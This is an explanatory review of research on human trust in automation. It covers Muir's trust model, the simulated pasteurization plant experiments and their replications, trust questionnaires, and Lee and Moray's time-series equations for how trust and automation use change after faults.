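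Motives are the hardest part of trust between people to apply to automation. Rempel and Paul Miller followed couples for two years and found that changes in trust depended less on how partners behaved in a conflict than on the motives each attributed to the other. An automated aid has no motives, but an operator still has to decide why it missed a leak, and that decision can play a similar part. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, cite work by de Visser, Pak and Shaw on how people respond when automation fails. Users may blame a temporary outside cause rather than the system, and so be slow to stop relying on it. An operator who blames every missed leak on a dirty sensor can keep trusting the aid through many failures.

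Rempel now also separates low trust, in which a person does not know what to expect, from distrust, in which the person confidently expects something bad. Jian and colleagues had concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because the higher a word was rated for one, the lower it tended to be rated for the other, with correlations of about −0.95. The two findings are compatible, because "deception" can be the opposite of trust in meaning even though a new operator neither trusts nor distrusts her aid.

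The difference affects calibration. Suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time. A newcomer who gives it even odds is off by 40 percentage points, while a colleague who is sure it is bad and gives it a 10 per cent chance is off by 80. The newcomer will probably learn how good the aid is from a few weeks of ordinary use, but her colleague may never look at its advice and so may never find out.

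### When trust is the wrong answer

Muir also crossed trust and distrust with the quality of the automation. For the leak aid, this gives four cases.

| | The aid is good | The aid is poor |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator trusts it** | She acts on its warnings and stops leaks early | She misses leaks that she could have found herself |
| **The operator distrusts it** | She walks the whole pipe every hour and wastes a useful tool | She ignores it and does as well as she can unaided |

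Overtrust and undertrust are the two mistakes among the four, and Ingram cites Muir's 1987 paper for both. Later researchers called the behaviour that results from overtrust "misuse" and the behaviour that results from undertrust "disuse". Distrust of a poor aid is appropriate, so a designer who only tries to raise trust will make matters worse whenever the aid is bad.

Whether an aid is "good" or "poor" also depends on the person using it. An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time is good for a trainee who is right 60 per cent of the time, but poor for an expert who is right 95 per cent. The two could reasonably treat the same aid differently.

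### Four ways to calibrate trust

In 1987, Muir made four recommendations for matching a user's trust to the quality of a decision aid. The designs described here illustrate how those recommendations might work for the leak aid.

Muir's first recommendation was that designers help users perceive how trustworthy an aid is. Sheridan and Hennessy had already separated perceived from actual trustworthiness, and Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) still consider the distinction crucial to calibrated trust. Beside each new warning, the leak aid could show its last fifty warnings and what the fitters found each time. If forty were real leaks, the operator can see that about one warning in five is false.

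But a list of warnings does not include the leaks the aid missed. To estimate how often it misses them, an engineer could open a drain valve at an unannounced time each month and record whether the aid flagged the leak. Even after a year in which the aid caught eleven of twelve test leaks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

Showing more of a system's workings can also do harm. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) argues that trustworthiness cues fail some users because people differ in their ability and motivation to judge such cues. The paper cites several studies in which technically sound explanations of an AI system's output led people to trust it too much. One possible reason is that users treat a detailed explanation as a sign of quality without checking it. A record of past results seems safer in this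 respect because it shows how often the aid was wrong.

Muir next recommended changing the standard by which users judge the aid. An operator who expects perfection may abandon a useful aid after one false alarm. Jieun Lee cites research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected perfect automation could stop using it once it made a mistake. Before an operator's first shift, a trainer could tell her that crews without the aid find six of ten test leaks, that the aid finds nine, and that most of the leaks it misses are slow ones under insulation. She can then judge the aid against what crews find without it.

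Such instruction has to be accurate because people act on it. In a 2018 driving study by Körber and colleagues, which Jieun Lee also describes, drivers given introductory information that encouraged trust in an automated driving system paid less attention than drivers who were not. Plant managers who wanted operators to accept the leak aid could reduce their attention in the same way by mentioning only the nine leaks in ten.

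She also advised designers to improve the user's ability to divide tasks between herself and the aid. Suppose that 60 per cent of possible leaks are sudden and 40 per cent are slow. The aid judges the sudden ones correctly 95 per cent of the time and the slow ones 65 per cent of the time, while the operator is right in 80 per cent of both. Her choices give these results:

She decides every case herself: 80 per cent correct

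She always follows the aid: 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 65 = 83 per cent

She follows it only on sudden leaks: 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89 per cent

To support the last choice, the screen could have separate settings for the two kinds of leak, so that she can leave sudden leaks to the aid and inspect possible slow ones herself. Knowing the aid's overall accuracy would not be enough, because if she knew only that it was right 83 per cent of the time and she was right 80 per cent of the time, she would always follow it and lose the extra six points.

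Muir's remaining recommendation was to find out which dimension of trust is poorly calibrated and correct only that one. The crossed table gives a trainer a list of things to check. The trainer could show the operator twenty recorded leaks, some of a kind new to the plant, and ask her to predict which ones the aid will detect. If she is right about the familiar leaks but too hopeful about the new ones, her judgement of the aid's competence is sound but her faith is excessive, and she needs practice with unusual leaks. A general warning to trust the aid less might lead her to doubt it on familiar leaks too, where she had been right.

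This would be the hardest recommendation to carry out. Twenty predictions provide little evidence about any one dimension, and an operator's views of competence, dependability and faith may rise and fall together. If they do, the trainer could tell that the operator's trust was too high but not which part to correct.

### Calibrating trust in AI advice

An AI adviser can be harder to assess than the leak aid, because fitters eventually find out whether a pipe was leaking. Fike and colleagues point out that much of the older research involved structured tasks, fairly stable feedback or a single source of advice. A patient using an AI adviser, for example, may have to weigh its recommendation against a doctor's, and may not learn for months which was better.

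Ingram ran two experiments with a program that classifies images to test Muir's advice about making trustworthiness visible. The first showed participants different displays of the program's confidence in its answers. The second added a heat map marking the parts of an image that most influenced the program's choice. Participants reported that they understood the program's decisions better with the heat map, and there were some signs that they preferred the more complicated displays, but Ingram described the overall results as inconclusive. Reports of better understanding also don't show that trust was calibrated, since someone can feel well informed and still follow bad advice.

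In a 2026 review, Fike and colleagues looked for evidence of what people do after an AI adviser makes a mistake. They searched one large database of journals in November 2025 and selected six studies of AI advice that involved risk, uncertainty or conflicting information. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Participants' trust ratings fell modestly after the errors, and their reliance on the advice fell even less. In a second study, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, people said they trusted AI advice less than human advice when the risk was high, but their reliance was again affected less than their stated trust.

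The other four studies did not directly measure whether people changed how much they followed the advice. None of the six used the formal methods for checking calibration that researchers had developed for weather forecasts by the 1970s. Six studies, chosen to show how researchers measure trust, cannot establish how people generally respond to AI errors. Still, the two that observed behaviour had similar results, which suggest a limit to Muir's first recommendation. A display may correct a user's opinion of an adviser without changing how she uses its advice. Muir's recommendation about dividing tasks addresses this problem more directly, because it concerns the decision itself.

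Fike and colleagues propose several remedies that researchers have yet to compare systematically. Accurate confidence displays and plain statements of uncertainty would put the first recommendation into practice. Prompts that appear when the user and the program disagree would help the user decide which to follow. Asking users to reflect after an error could show them what kind of mistake the program makes and where their trust needs correcting. Fike and colleagues want researchers to test how all of these remedies affect reliance under realistic pressure, and not only whether users find the system more credible. None of the six studies tried Muir's most specific proposal, which was to identify the part of a person's trust that is wrong and retrain only that part.

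## Could trust be measured, and did it predict what operators did?

Muir tested her theory in two experiments for her 1989 doctoral thesis, and she and Moray published the experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). She asked operators of a simulated plant to rate their trust in its automation and recorded what they did with it. Engineers could use such ratings only if they changed with the automation's quality and helped predict when operators would use it and how closely they would watch it.

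### The pasteurization plant

The simulated plant pasteurizes milk. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the program for her own experiments and described it in detail. Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump moves it to a heater, where steam warms it. A three-way valve then directs the milk according to its temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurized and goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and is discarded, while cooler milk returns to the main vat to be heated again.

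The operator always sets the flow and temperature of the steam by hand, but she can choose manual or automatic control for the pump. In manual mode she types in a target for the flow of milk, and in automatic mode a controller matches the pump to the milk coming into the plant. Her score is the pasteurized milk as a percentage of all the milk that has left the main vat.

She has to consider the heater when she sets the pump, because the steam warms the milk less when it flows faster. Suppose milk enters the heater at 10 degrees and leaves at 78, near the middle of the permitted range. If the pump moves 10 per cent more milk and the steam supplies the same heat, the milk warms by about 62 degrees instead of 68 and leaves at 72, which is still hot enough. With 15 per cent more milk, it leaves at 69 degrees and the valve sends it back.

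She also has to keep about 500 litres in the main vat, because the plant shuts down if the vat runs dry. If 20 litres flowed in each second and the pump moved 22 out, the vat would be empty in just over four minutes.

### Nine pumps and nine questions

Muir's operators were graduate students. In one experiment they had experience of process control or thermodynamics, and in the other they were studying engineering. Jieun Lee lists six operators, all men, for the experiment she set out to repeat. They trained for at least seven sessions, continuing until they scored 80 per cent, and could earn a bonus.

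After training, the operators worked with a series of plants in which the pump might be faulty. Muir varied the pump's control (whether it moved the amount of milk that the operator or controller requested) separately from its display (whether the screen showed the true flow). Each could be accurate, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong by a varying amount, which makes nine combinations. In Jieun Lee's version, a constant error meant a value 10 per cent too high, and the varying error in the control was usually less than 4 per cent either way. The table shows what happens when an operator asks for 20 litres a second.

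| | Honest display | Display reads 10 per cent high | Display varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate control** | 20 flow, 20 shown | 20 flow, 22 shown | 20 flow, about 20 shown |
| **Control 10 per cent high** | 22 flow, 22 shown | 22 flow, 24.2 shown | 22 flow, about 22 shown |
| **Control varies** | About 20 flow, true figure shown | About 20 flow, 10 per cent more shown | About 20 flow, a slightly different figure shown |

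An operator who sets the pump to 20 but sees a reading of 22 cannot tell from that reading whether the control or the display is wrong, so she has to check elsewhere in the plant. If the main vat is slowly draining, for example, the pump really is moving too much milk.

After each run, the operators answered nine questions by marking a line that ran from "not at all" or "none at all" to "extremely high". Three questions were about trust itself: trust in the pump to respond accurately, in its display, and in the pump overall. The other six covered the components of Muir's model. For example, the dependability question was how far the operator could count on the pump to do its job, and the faith question was how well the pump would cope with other conditions in the future. Jieun Lee's lines were 100 millimetres long, so each mark gave a score out of 100.

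The researchers compared these ratings with each operator's score, the number of times he adjusted the pump by hand, and the share of time he left it on automatic. Muir and Moray also studied how much operators monitored the pump.

Jieun Lee replicated the experiment twice at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The first replication had twelve men, seven of them from engineering. The second had six women and six men, all studying engineering. She dropped the data from operators who let the vat run dry, which left nine people in the first replication and ten in the second.

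### What raised and lowered trust

Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the pump was. The competence question asked how well the pump performed its function and produced the requested flow. The question about responsibility, the other expectation Muir had taken from Barber, asked how well the pump did its intended job in the system and maintained the volume of milk. Operators could answer it by judging what the pump did for the plant as a whole, not just whether it obeyed a command, without having to decide whether a pump can put anyone's interests before its own.

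Given this wording, it is less surprising that both replications reversed the result. In the men-only replication, responsibility accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in overall trust and competence for 62 per cent. In the engineering replication, responsibility was the best predictor for seven of the nine pumps. But the two ratings are hard to separate because they rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.79 among the men. In all three experiments, trust followed the operator's opinion of how well the pump performed, but the results differed on whether performing well meant obeying commands or keeping the plant running.

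Jieun Lee thinks that whether competence or responsibility better predicted trust may depend on how people worked. Competence was the better predictor for three men who ran the pump by hand throughout, and responsibility was better for three others who left it on automatic throughout. This seems reasonable, since someone who types in commands has reason to care whether the pump carries them out, but the evidence comes from only six people.

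*Trust in automation. Part II* reported that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even when it had no effect on overall system performance. The replications support this finding. The men's trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a varying one, although their performance scores differed by less than one point. In the engineering replication, a varying display lowered trust from 84 to 75. Performance scores were three points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

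A control that moved 10 per cent too much milk had nearly the opposite effect. Scores fell from about 95 to 91 among the men and from about 89 to 84 among the engineering students. Trust fell by four and six points respectively, too little to distinguish from chance in such small groups. The operators may have judged the pump more by the steadiness of its display than by how much milk it moved. If so, a trust rating is a poor guide to how well a machine is working. A larger experiment might find that both kinds of fault reduce trust, as the original experiment did.

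An operator may be right to lower her trust rating for a pump after a harmless fault, because an unsteady display could be an early symptom of something worse and she has no other warning. Her lower trust becomes a problem later if she takes over a job that the pump was doing properly.

Other experiments suggest that consequences do affect trust. Kelly and colleagues describe a small air traffic control simulation by Masalonis and co-workers. Controllers trusted an automated aid less after it failed to warn them of a conflict between aircraft than after it gave a false alarm. The researchers attributed this to the more serious consequences of a missed conflict.

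Muir also found that trust fell as faults grew larger, along what looked like an exponential curve. On such a curve, the first small error lowers trust the most. For example, if each additional step of error removed a fifth of the remaining trust, the first step would lower a rating of 100 by twenty points, and the fourth would lower it by only about ten. Kelly and colleagues contrast this result with a study by Moffa and Stokes, in which medical staff using a decision support program ignored small discrepancies and doubted the program only when the discrepancies were large. Moffa and Stokes suspected that the staff deferred to the program as an expert. The staff also had less opportunity to notice a pattern, because each diagnosis was different, whereas a pump operator sees the same small error repeatedly.

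### How far distrust spread

Muir and Moray found that distrust of one part of a plant spread little beyond that part. Operators who saw a pump's display perform badly also lost trust in that pump's control, although the control was working properly. They did not lose trust in an independent automatic component of the same plant, or in other systems. If distrust spread through a whole plant, a single faulty gauge could lead operators to abandon equipment that worked well. Kelly and colleagues point out that even the limited spread can lead operators to monitor needlessly and override good decisions.

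In the engineering replication, distrust again spread from the pump's display to its control. Trust in the control averaged 81 when the display was accurate and 69 when its accuracy varied. The men-only replication did not detect this effect.

Some spread of distrust within a pump is reasonable. An operator judges how well the control is working largely by reading the display. When the display becomes unreliable, she loses much of her evidence about the control and should be less sure of it, even if it works perfectly. She has less reason to doubt a component that she can check by other means, and Muir's operators seem to have made this distinction.

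The independent component was apparently the three-way valve. Jieun Lee reports that the original experiment found no significant effect for the valve, so she asked her own operators only about the pump. Neither of her replications could therefore test whether distrust stays confined to the pump. Researchers have since studied trust in systems with several components, but mostly in industrial or military settings. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, warns that the results may not apply to consumer products such as smart speakers, which untrained people use for low-risk tasks they can easily interrupt.

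### Did trust predict use and monitoring?

Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. When operators distrusted the automation, they rejected it and preferred to do the work by hand. On average they left the pump on automatic only 12 per cent of the time, and they still scored 97 per cent.

The replications found a much weaker connection between trust and time on automatic. The correlation was 0.31 in the men-only replication, so differences in trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. In the engineering replication it was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

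These correlations are a weak test of the claim. The figure of 0.31 comes from 324 ratings, but only nine people gave them, and six of the nine never changed modes. An operator who always ran the pump by hand did so whether the pump was good or bad, and whatever he thought of it. Data from such people can show whether those who prefer automatic mode give higher ratings, but not whether an individual operator uses automation more as his trust in it rises. Testing that would require operators who switch back and forth, and a separate analysis of each person.

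Operators also had reasons other than trust for choosing a mode. Many of the men in the first replication found the plant difficult and expected the automatic pump to earn them a better score. The engineering students rated their confidence in running the pump themselves. They left it on automatic 31 per cent of the time when they trusted the pump more than themselves and 25 per cent when they trusted themselves more, a small difference in the expected direction.

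*Trust in automation. Part II* found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, as Sheridan and Moray's earlier reasoning about when a look is worthwhile would suggest. The replications did not measure monitoring, so this finding has less support from later work on the same plant than the others.

*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) partly tested outside the laboratory whether trust predicted behaviour. The researchers observed experienced railway signallers in four British control centres for 90 minutes each. The signallers supervised Automated Route Setting, a program that sets routes for trains according to the timetable. The observers recorded when each signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling, and whether those who were monitoring sat up or leaned back. They expected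 signallers with less trust to monitor more, intervene more and relax less. Groups that differed in how often they intervened, or in how much time they spent on other things, differed significantly in some dimensions of trust.

The signallers rarely turned their automation off. When they doubted it, they set one route themselves before the program could, or disabled it over one section of track. The milk plant does not allow this kind of partial intervention. Measuring only the time on automatic, as the pasteurizer studies did, would have shown almost constant use and missed most of the signallers' distrust.

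### Faith first, or dependability?

Muir had predicted that trust would rest on predictability at first, then on dependability and finally on faith. She and Moray found the reverse. Faith best predicted overall trust early on, then dependability, and finally, in experienced operators, predictability.

They reached this result with stepwise regression, which picks the rating that best predicts overall trust and then adds others only if they improve the prediction. They applied it to ratings from the first training session, the last training session and a later run with an accurate pump. The finding that faith came first means that the beginners who expected the pump to cope with future conditions were also those who said they trusted it, and that their ratings of its predictability predicted their trust less well. It does not mean that beginners had a great deal of faith in the pump.

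A simple explanation for this order is that a beginner has seen little of the pump, so her overall trust and her answer to the question on faith are both largely guesses about how it will behave. After several weeks, she has watched the pump for hours and can base her trust on its record. Couples may differ because they have usually observed each other for some time before anyone asks them about trust.

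The researchers who set out to repeat the experiment predicted in their published plan, *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, that faith would come first, as it had in the original. But Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, reported that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Jieun Lee's thesis gives the figures for the men-only replication. After the men first used the automatic pump, dependability accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in overall trust, faith for 45 per cent and predictability for 42 per cent. Dependability still accounted for 90 per cent at the end, in a run where both the pump and its display were accurate.

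The original operators were engineers, so the second replication used engineering students. Dependability again predicted trust best, except at the end of training, when faith did. Jieun Lee asked the same three questions of drivers in a simulated, partly automated car, and dependability was again the most important overall.

| | Original experiment | Men-only replication | Engineering replication |
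|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 6 men | 12 men, 9 analysed | 6 women and 6 men, 10 analysed |
| Bonus for performance | Yes | No | No |
| Training | At least 7 sessions and a score of 80 per cent | At least 7 sessions and a score of 80 per cent | 7 sessions or a score of 80 per cent |
| Runs with each pump | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average score | 97 per cent | 94 per cent | 87 per cent |
| Time on automatic | 12 per cent | 64 per cent | 27 per cent |
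| Best predictor of trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, but faith at the end of training |

Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, reported two further experiments in which dependability was the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith became important later. One of these used engineering students and probably overlaps with the engineering replication in the thesis, which draws on the same paper, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations. All of this work also comes from one group of collaborators using one version of the program.

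Jieun Lee offers several reasons why her results differ from Muir's. People in 2018 had grown up with automation and were more willing to use it, as the time they spent in automatic mode suggests. Japanese and Canadian students may also differ in how they trust. She also could not reproduce the plant exactly. She set the normal flow at 20 litres a second, but a picture of the original screen shows 80, and she thinks the larger numbers may have made the faults easier to see. Muir's operators could detect the faults. Nine of the twelve men in the first replication knew that something was wrong, but they could not say how the control faults differed from the display faults.

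Chance could also explain the difference. If each of the six original operators contributed one set of ratings at each stage, the regression had six data points. A correlation of 0.8 among six people is compatible with a true correlation from about zero to 0.98. Because the three ratings are closely related, one unusual operator can determine which appears to predict trust best. Jieun Lee calculated that she would need ten people to detect the link between faith and early trust that Muir and Moray had found, but she had nine after excluding those whose plants shut down.

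The wording of the questions raises another doubt, because counting on a pump to do its job is nearly what people mean by trusting it. An operator who gives similar answers about dependability and overall trust may be answering the same question twice. If so, the fact that dependability best predicted trust in the replications is weak evidence about how trust develops. This overlap would not explain the original result, though, since Muir's operators answered the same questions in English and faith was the better predictor.

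The entry *Trust in automation. Part II* in FORRT's online atlas of replication studies lists the 2021 experiment as a failed replication. That is fair for the order in which the components of trust became important, and designers should not rely on either order. But it is too harsh for the work as a whole, because a varying display lowered trust in both of Jieun Lee's replications, and in one of them distrust spread from the display to the control, as Muir and Moray had found.

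It is less certain whether results from students apply to working operators. Balfe and colleagues point out that students know little about the industry they are simulating, have only a short time to develop trust, and work for artificial rewards. Among the signallers, understanding of the automation was the strongest dimension of trust, ahead of the reliability and competence that laboratory studies had emphasised. Their program does not indicate which route it will set next, so a signaller who cannot predict what it will do cannot tell when to step in. Muir's questionnaire had no question about understanding, so her operators could not report whether it mattered to them.

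### A questionnaire built from words

Muir and other researchers had written their questions to fit their own theories. Jian and colleagues instead built a questionnaire from their study of words related to trust. They started with 138 words from dictionaries, thesauruses and earlier questionnaires, and asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English to sort them and to describe trust in writing. They added words from these descriptions and dropped unrelated or ambiguous ones, such as "assertion", which some students linked with trust and others with distrust.

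Larger groups then rated the remaining words and compared them in pairs. A cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, gave twelve clusters, and the researchers wrote one statement for each. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the questionnaire in 2000. Users rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust: that the system is deceptive, that it behaves in an underhanded way, that its actions will do harm, that the user is suspicious of it, and that the user is wary of it. The other seven are that the system provides security, has integrity, is dependable and is reliable, and that the user is confident in it, can trust it and is familiar with it.

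To get a single score, a researcher can reverse the five ratings of distrust, so that a 1 becomes a 7, and average all twelve ratings. This makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust, as the word ratings had suggested. Even then, the average can mislead when the machine is simple. Suppose an operator has used a bad pump for years. She gives it 2 for confidence, security, dependability, reliability and trust. She gives it 6 for both wariness and suspicion, and 4 for harm. She does not think a pump can deceive anyone, so she rates it 1 for both deceptive and underhanded behaviour, and a neutral 4 for integrity. She knows the pump well, so she gives familiarity a 7. Her average is 3.6, not far below the scale's midpoint of 4. Without the four statements about honesty and familiarity, it would be 2.3, which is closer to what she thinks of the pump.

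Such statements show a drawback of starting from words. The students who rated the words were thinking about automated systems in general, not a particular machine whose faults the researchers knew. The study could show which words belong together, but not whether a person's score would fall when a machine got worse. Muir's questionnaire was cruder but better in this respect, because she knew which of her pumps were faulty.

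Trust measures also differ in length. John Lee and Moray asked their operators a single question about overall trust after each trial, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Kelly and colleagues describe a questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor with 25 statements, five for each of five components, including personal attachment to the system. A researcher can ask one question many times in an afternoon and follow how trust changes, but the answers don't show which part of it changed. A long questionnaire gives more detail, but operators can hardly complete it during a task.

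It is still in doubt whether any of these ratings predict behaviour. Ranes and colleagues found gaps between stated trust and behaviour among aviators in 2025, and Fike and colleagues found them in studies of AI advice in 2026. These gaps are a good reason not to substitute questionnaires for observing what people do. They are weaker evidence that the ratings fail to measure attitudes, since workload and other pressures also affect what people hand over to a machine.

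## How did trust change after a fault, and when did operators take over?

In an experiment published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray let operators run a plant for hours while it worked properly, then introduced a fault. They asked for a trust rating after every trial. This design was better suited to showing whether operators stop using a machine once they lose trust in it. The later first replication of Muir's experiment could not show this because most of the men never switched modes.

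### Sixty trials and two faults

The plant was another simulated pasteurizer, this time for orange juice. The operator could run each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*). Patton (2023) reports eighteen participants in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Each completed ten training trials and fifty experimental trials of six minutes over three days, about six hours in total.

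A pump responded inaccurately on trial 26 but worked again on the next trial. A second, continuous fault began at trial 40. According to Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, the pump failed on every trial of one day. Raeth and Reising (1998), who had heard from both Lee and Moray, give the average size of the faults as 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*. An operator who asked for 20 litres a second from a pump with a 20 per cent fault would get about 16 or 24. The flow would also keep changing, because each fault combined a constant error with random variation.

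Trust ratings on the ten-point scale rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee reports in his thesis that both kinds of fault affected trust over several trials, so one good trial was not enough to restore it fully.

The instructions may have shaped these ratings. Participants were told to "assess the plant's performance based on four criteria", which were trust, predictability, dependability and faith. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this encouraged people to tie their trust closely to the plant's performance. A participant who thought the pump was sound and had performed badly only through bad luck had no obvious way to express that.

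### The trust equation

Lee and Moray began with ordinary linear regression. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, report that it pointed to two influences on trust: whether the system had a fault, and how well it performed, measured as output divided by input. But a regression on the current trial has no memory. It gives the same trust for two equally good trials, even if the pump failed just before one of them. Lee and Moray therefore turned to time-series analysis, which is designed for measurements that depend on earlier ones. Raeth and Reising print the equation with its fitted coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it is

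Trust(t) = 0.570 Trust(t−1) − 0.740 Fault(t) + 0.296 Fault(t−1) + 0.062 Performance(t) − 0.013 Performance(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous one. The general form also has a random term for variation the other terms don't account for.

The first coefficient means that an operator carries 57 per cent of her last trust rating into the new trial. The rest comes from what happens in the plant. If the plant performs steadily without faults, these contributions balance and her trust settles at one level.

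In the equation, performance runs from 0 to 100, and a ten-point increase immediately raises the operator's trust by 0.62. The score measures the operator and the automation together, so if she works around a bad pump skilfully, the equation predicts that she will trust the system more, even though some of the performance is due to her own skill.

Faults are coded from 1 (15 per cent) to 4 (35 per cent). Each step up the code immediately lowers trust by 0.74 of a point, about as much as a fall of twelve points in performance. The coefficient for the pump's fault on the previous trial is positive because the previous trust rating already includes the damage from that fault. Carrying 57 per cent of the damage forward would be too much, and the positive term offsets part of it. The small negative coefficient for earlier performance makes the same kind of correction in the other direction.

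The table shows the equation applied to one faulty trial under invented conditions. The plant has been performing at 80 for a long time. A fault with code 2 lasts one trial and lowers performance to 70.

| Trial | Carried over from last rating | From faults | From performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 5.19 | 0 | 3.92 | 9.11 |
| Faulty trial | 5.19 | −1.48 | 3.30 | 7.01 |
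| First good trial | 4.00 | +0.59 | 4.05 | 8.64 |
| Second good trial | 4.92 | 0 | 3.92 | 8.84 |
| Third good trial | 5.04 | 0 | 3.92 | 8.96 |

Trust falls by 2.1 points after a fault and regains about three quarters of that on the first good trial. Recovery then slows, with the remaining gap shrinking by 43 per cent per trial.

Under this equation, if the same fault continues and performance stays at 70, trust keeps falling, from 7.0 to 6.5 to 6.3, and levels out at 5.9. If the operator learned to work around the fault and brought performance back to 80, trust would partly recover, to about 7.0, without any repair to the pump.

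Lee and Moray's equation looks back only one trial because including older trials did not improve the fit. Moray explained to Raeth and Reising that the software started with the current trial and added earlier trials one at a time. In the equation, an older fault still has some effect on trust, because each rating depends partly on the one before it, but that effect fades quickly, halving in a little over one trial. Kelly and colleagues therefore slightly overstated the result when they concluded that only the one or two most recent experiences affect trust.

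The experiment could not show much about how a history of failures affects trust, because each participant met only two faults, one brief and one continuous. It is hard to tell from so few whether a second failure reduces trust more than the first, or whether trust recovers more slowly each time. The equation assumes that a fault of a given size always lowers trust by the same amount, whether the pump has run perfectly for a year or broke down that morning, which seems unlikely to be true of real operators.

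The formula can also give values above the top of the trust scale, which stops at 10. If performance stays at 100 with no faults, predicted trust settles at 11.4. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object more broadly that nobody has explained why trust should be a simple weighted sum of these quantities, and that the equation applies only to systems whose faults and performance have been measured in the same way. The coefficients describe eighteen people in one simulated plant, and another plant would need its own.

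### Do all errors cost the same amount of trust?

Yang and colleagues studied the same trial-by-trial changes with far more errors. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and later had to pick out the ones they had seen. On each of forty trials, a participant chose between two pictures, received a recommendation from a computer aid, made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and then rated her trust in the aid. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

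A wrong recommendation lowered trust by more than a right one raised it, as Lee and Moray's ratings had suggested. The same kind of error lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong than when it was right. The 1992 equation allows for something similar through its separate performance term. In the worked example, the fault alone lowers trust by 1.48 points, and the lost output lowers it by another 0.62.

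The equation leaves out another of their results. Participants gained more trust from a correct recommendation when their own first answer had been wrong. They also lost slightly more trust from an incorrect recommendation when their own answer had been right, although that difference was marginal. Participants seem to have judged the aid partly by how well they could do without it.

Dekarske and colleagues tested whether a model of trust needs memory. Eighty people searched a hidden grid online for unusual circles, alongside an automatic searcher that reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of those it found. The searcher's ability changed from trial to trial for one group and stayed fixed for 21 trials at a time for the other. A time-series model predicted trust better than ordinary regression in the group with frequent changes, and the gain was moderate when the researchers tried each group's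 model on the other. This is roughly what one would expect, since users have little reason to change their opinion of a machine that keeps behaving the same way.

An average curve may also hide differences between people. Dekarske and colleagues describe work by Guo and Yang and by Bhat and co-workers that grouped participants by how their trust changed. Some revised their trust steadily in line with the evidence, others swung back and forth, and others hardly trusted the machine at all. An equation in which trust mostly returns after one good trial would be badly wrong for the last group.

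### When trust falls below self-confidence

An operator whose trust in the pump controller falls may still leave it running if she doubts her own ability to run the pump even more. After watching how people responded to the faults in 1992, Lee and Moray suggested that operators use the automatic controller while they trust it more than they trust themselves, and take over when they trust themselves more.

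Suppose an operator trusts the controller at 60 out of 100 and rates her own manual control at 80. Her trainee trusts the same controller at 40 and rates his own manual control at 20. By this rule, she runs the pump by hand while he leaves it on automatic, even though he trusts the controller less than she does.

Lee and Moray published a model of these choices in 1994. Raeth and Reising give its form:

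Use(t) = φ Use(t−1) + A₁ [Trust(t) − Self-confidence(t)] + A₂ Bias + noise

Use is the percentage of the work left to the automation. The first term represents inertia, the tendency to carry on as before. Bias is an operator's general readiness to use automation, regardless of her current view of this controller. The A's are weights.

An invented example shows the effects of inertia and bias. In it, φ is 0.6, A₁ is 0.5, the whole bias term contributes 20 points, and noise is ignored. An operator whose trust exceeds her self-confidence by 20 points settles at leaving the pump on automatic 75 per cent of the time. A fault then lowers her trust by 40 points, leaving it 20 points below her self-confidence. She leaves the pump on automatic for 55 per cent of the next trial, then 43, then 36, and eventually 25. A colleague with the same ratings but a bias worth 30 points starts at 100 per cent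 and settles at 50, so someone who watched only him might conclude that he had not noticed the fault.

In the study of AI errors by Klingbeil and colleagues, people's trust ratings fell modestly and their reliance on the AI fell less. Inertia and self-confidence may help to explain this. People may have been slow to change a habit, or they may still have thought the AI was more likely to be right than they were.

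In his thesis, Lee tested the model on the three automatic controllers, and it accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in their use. A further experiment with different faults gave a similar result and showed that the biases he had estimated from people's switching corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. This correspondence is useful support, because a bias estimated from behaviour could otherwise be little more than a name for whatever trust and self-confidence do not explain in each person's behaviour.

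Kelly and colleagues conclude that trust falls because of faults in the system, real or apparent, while self-confidence falls because of the operator's own bad experiences. The two change separately only if the operator can tell her own effect on the plant from the controller's. If the level in a vat drops and she cannot tell whether the pump or her own setting is to blame, her trust in the controller and her self-confidence may both fall. The difference between them then hardly changes, so the model does not predict that she will take over, even though she now trusts the controller less.

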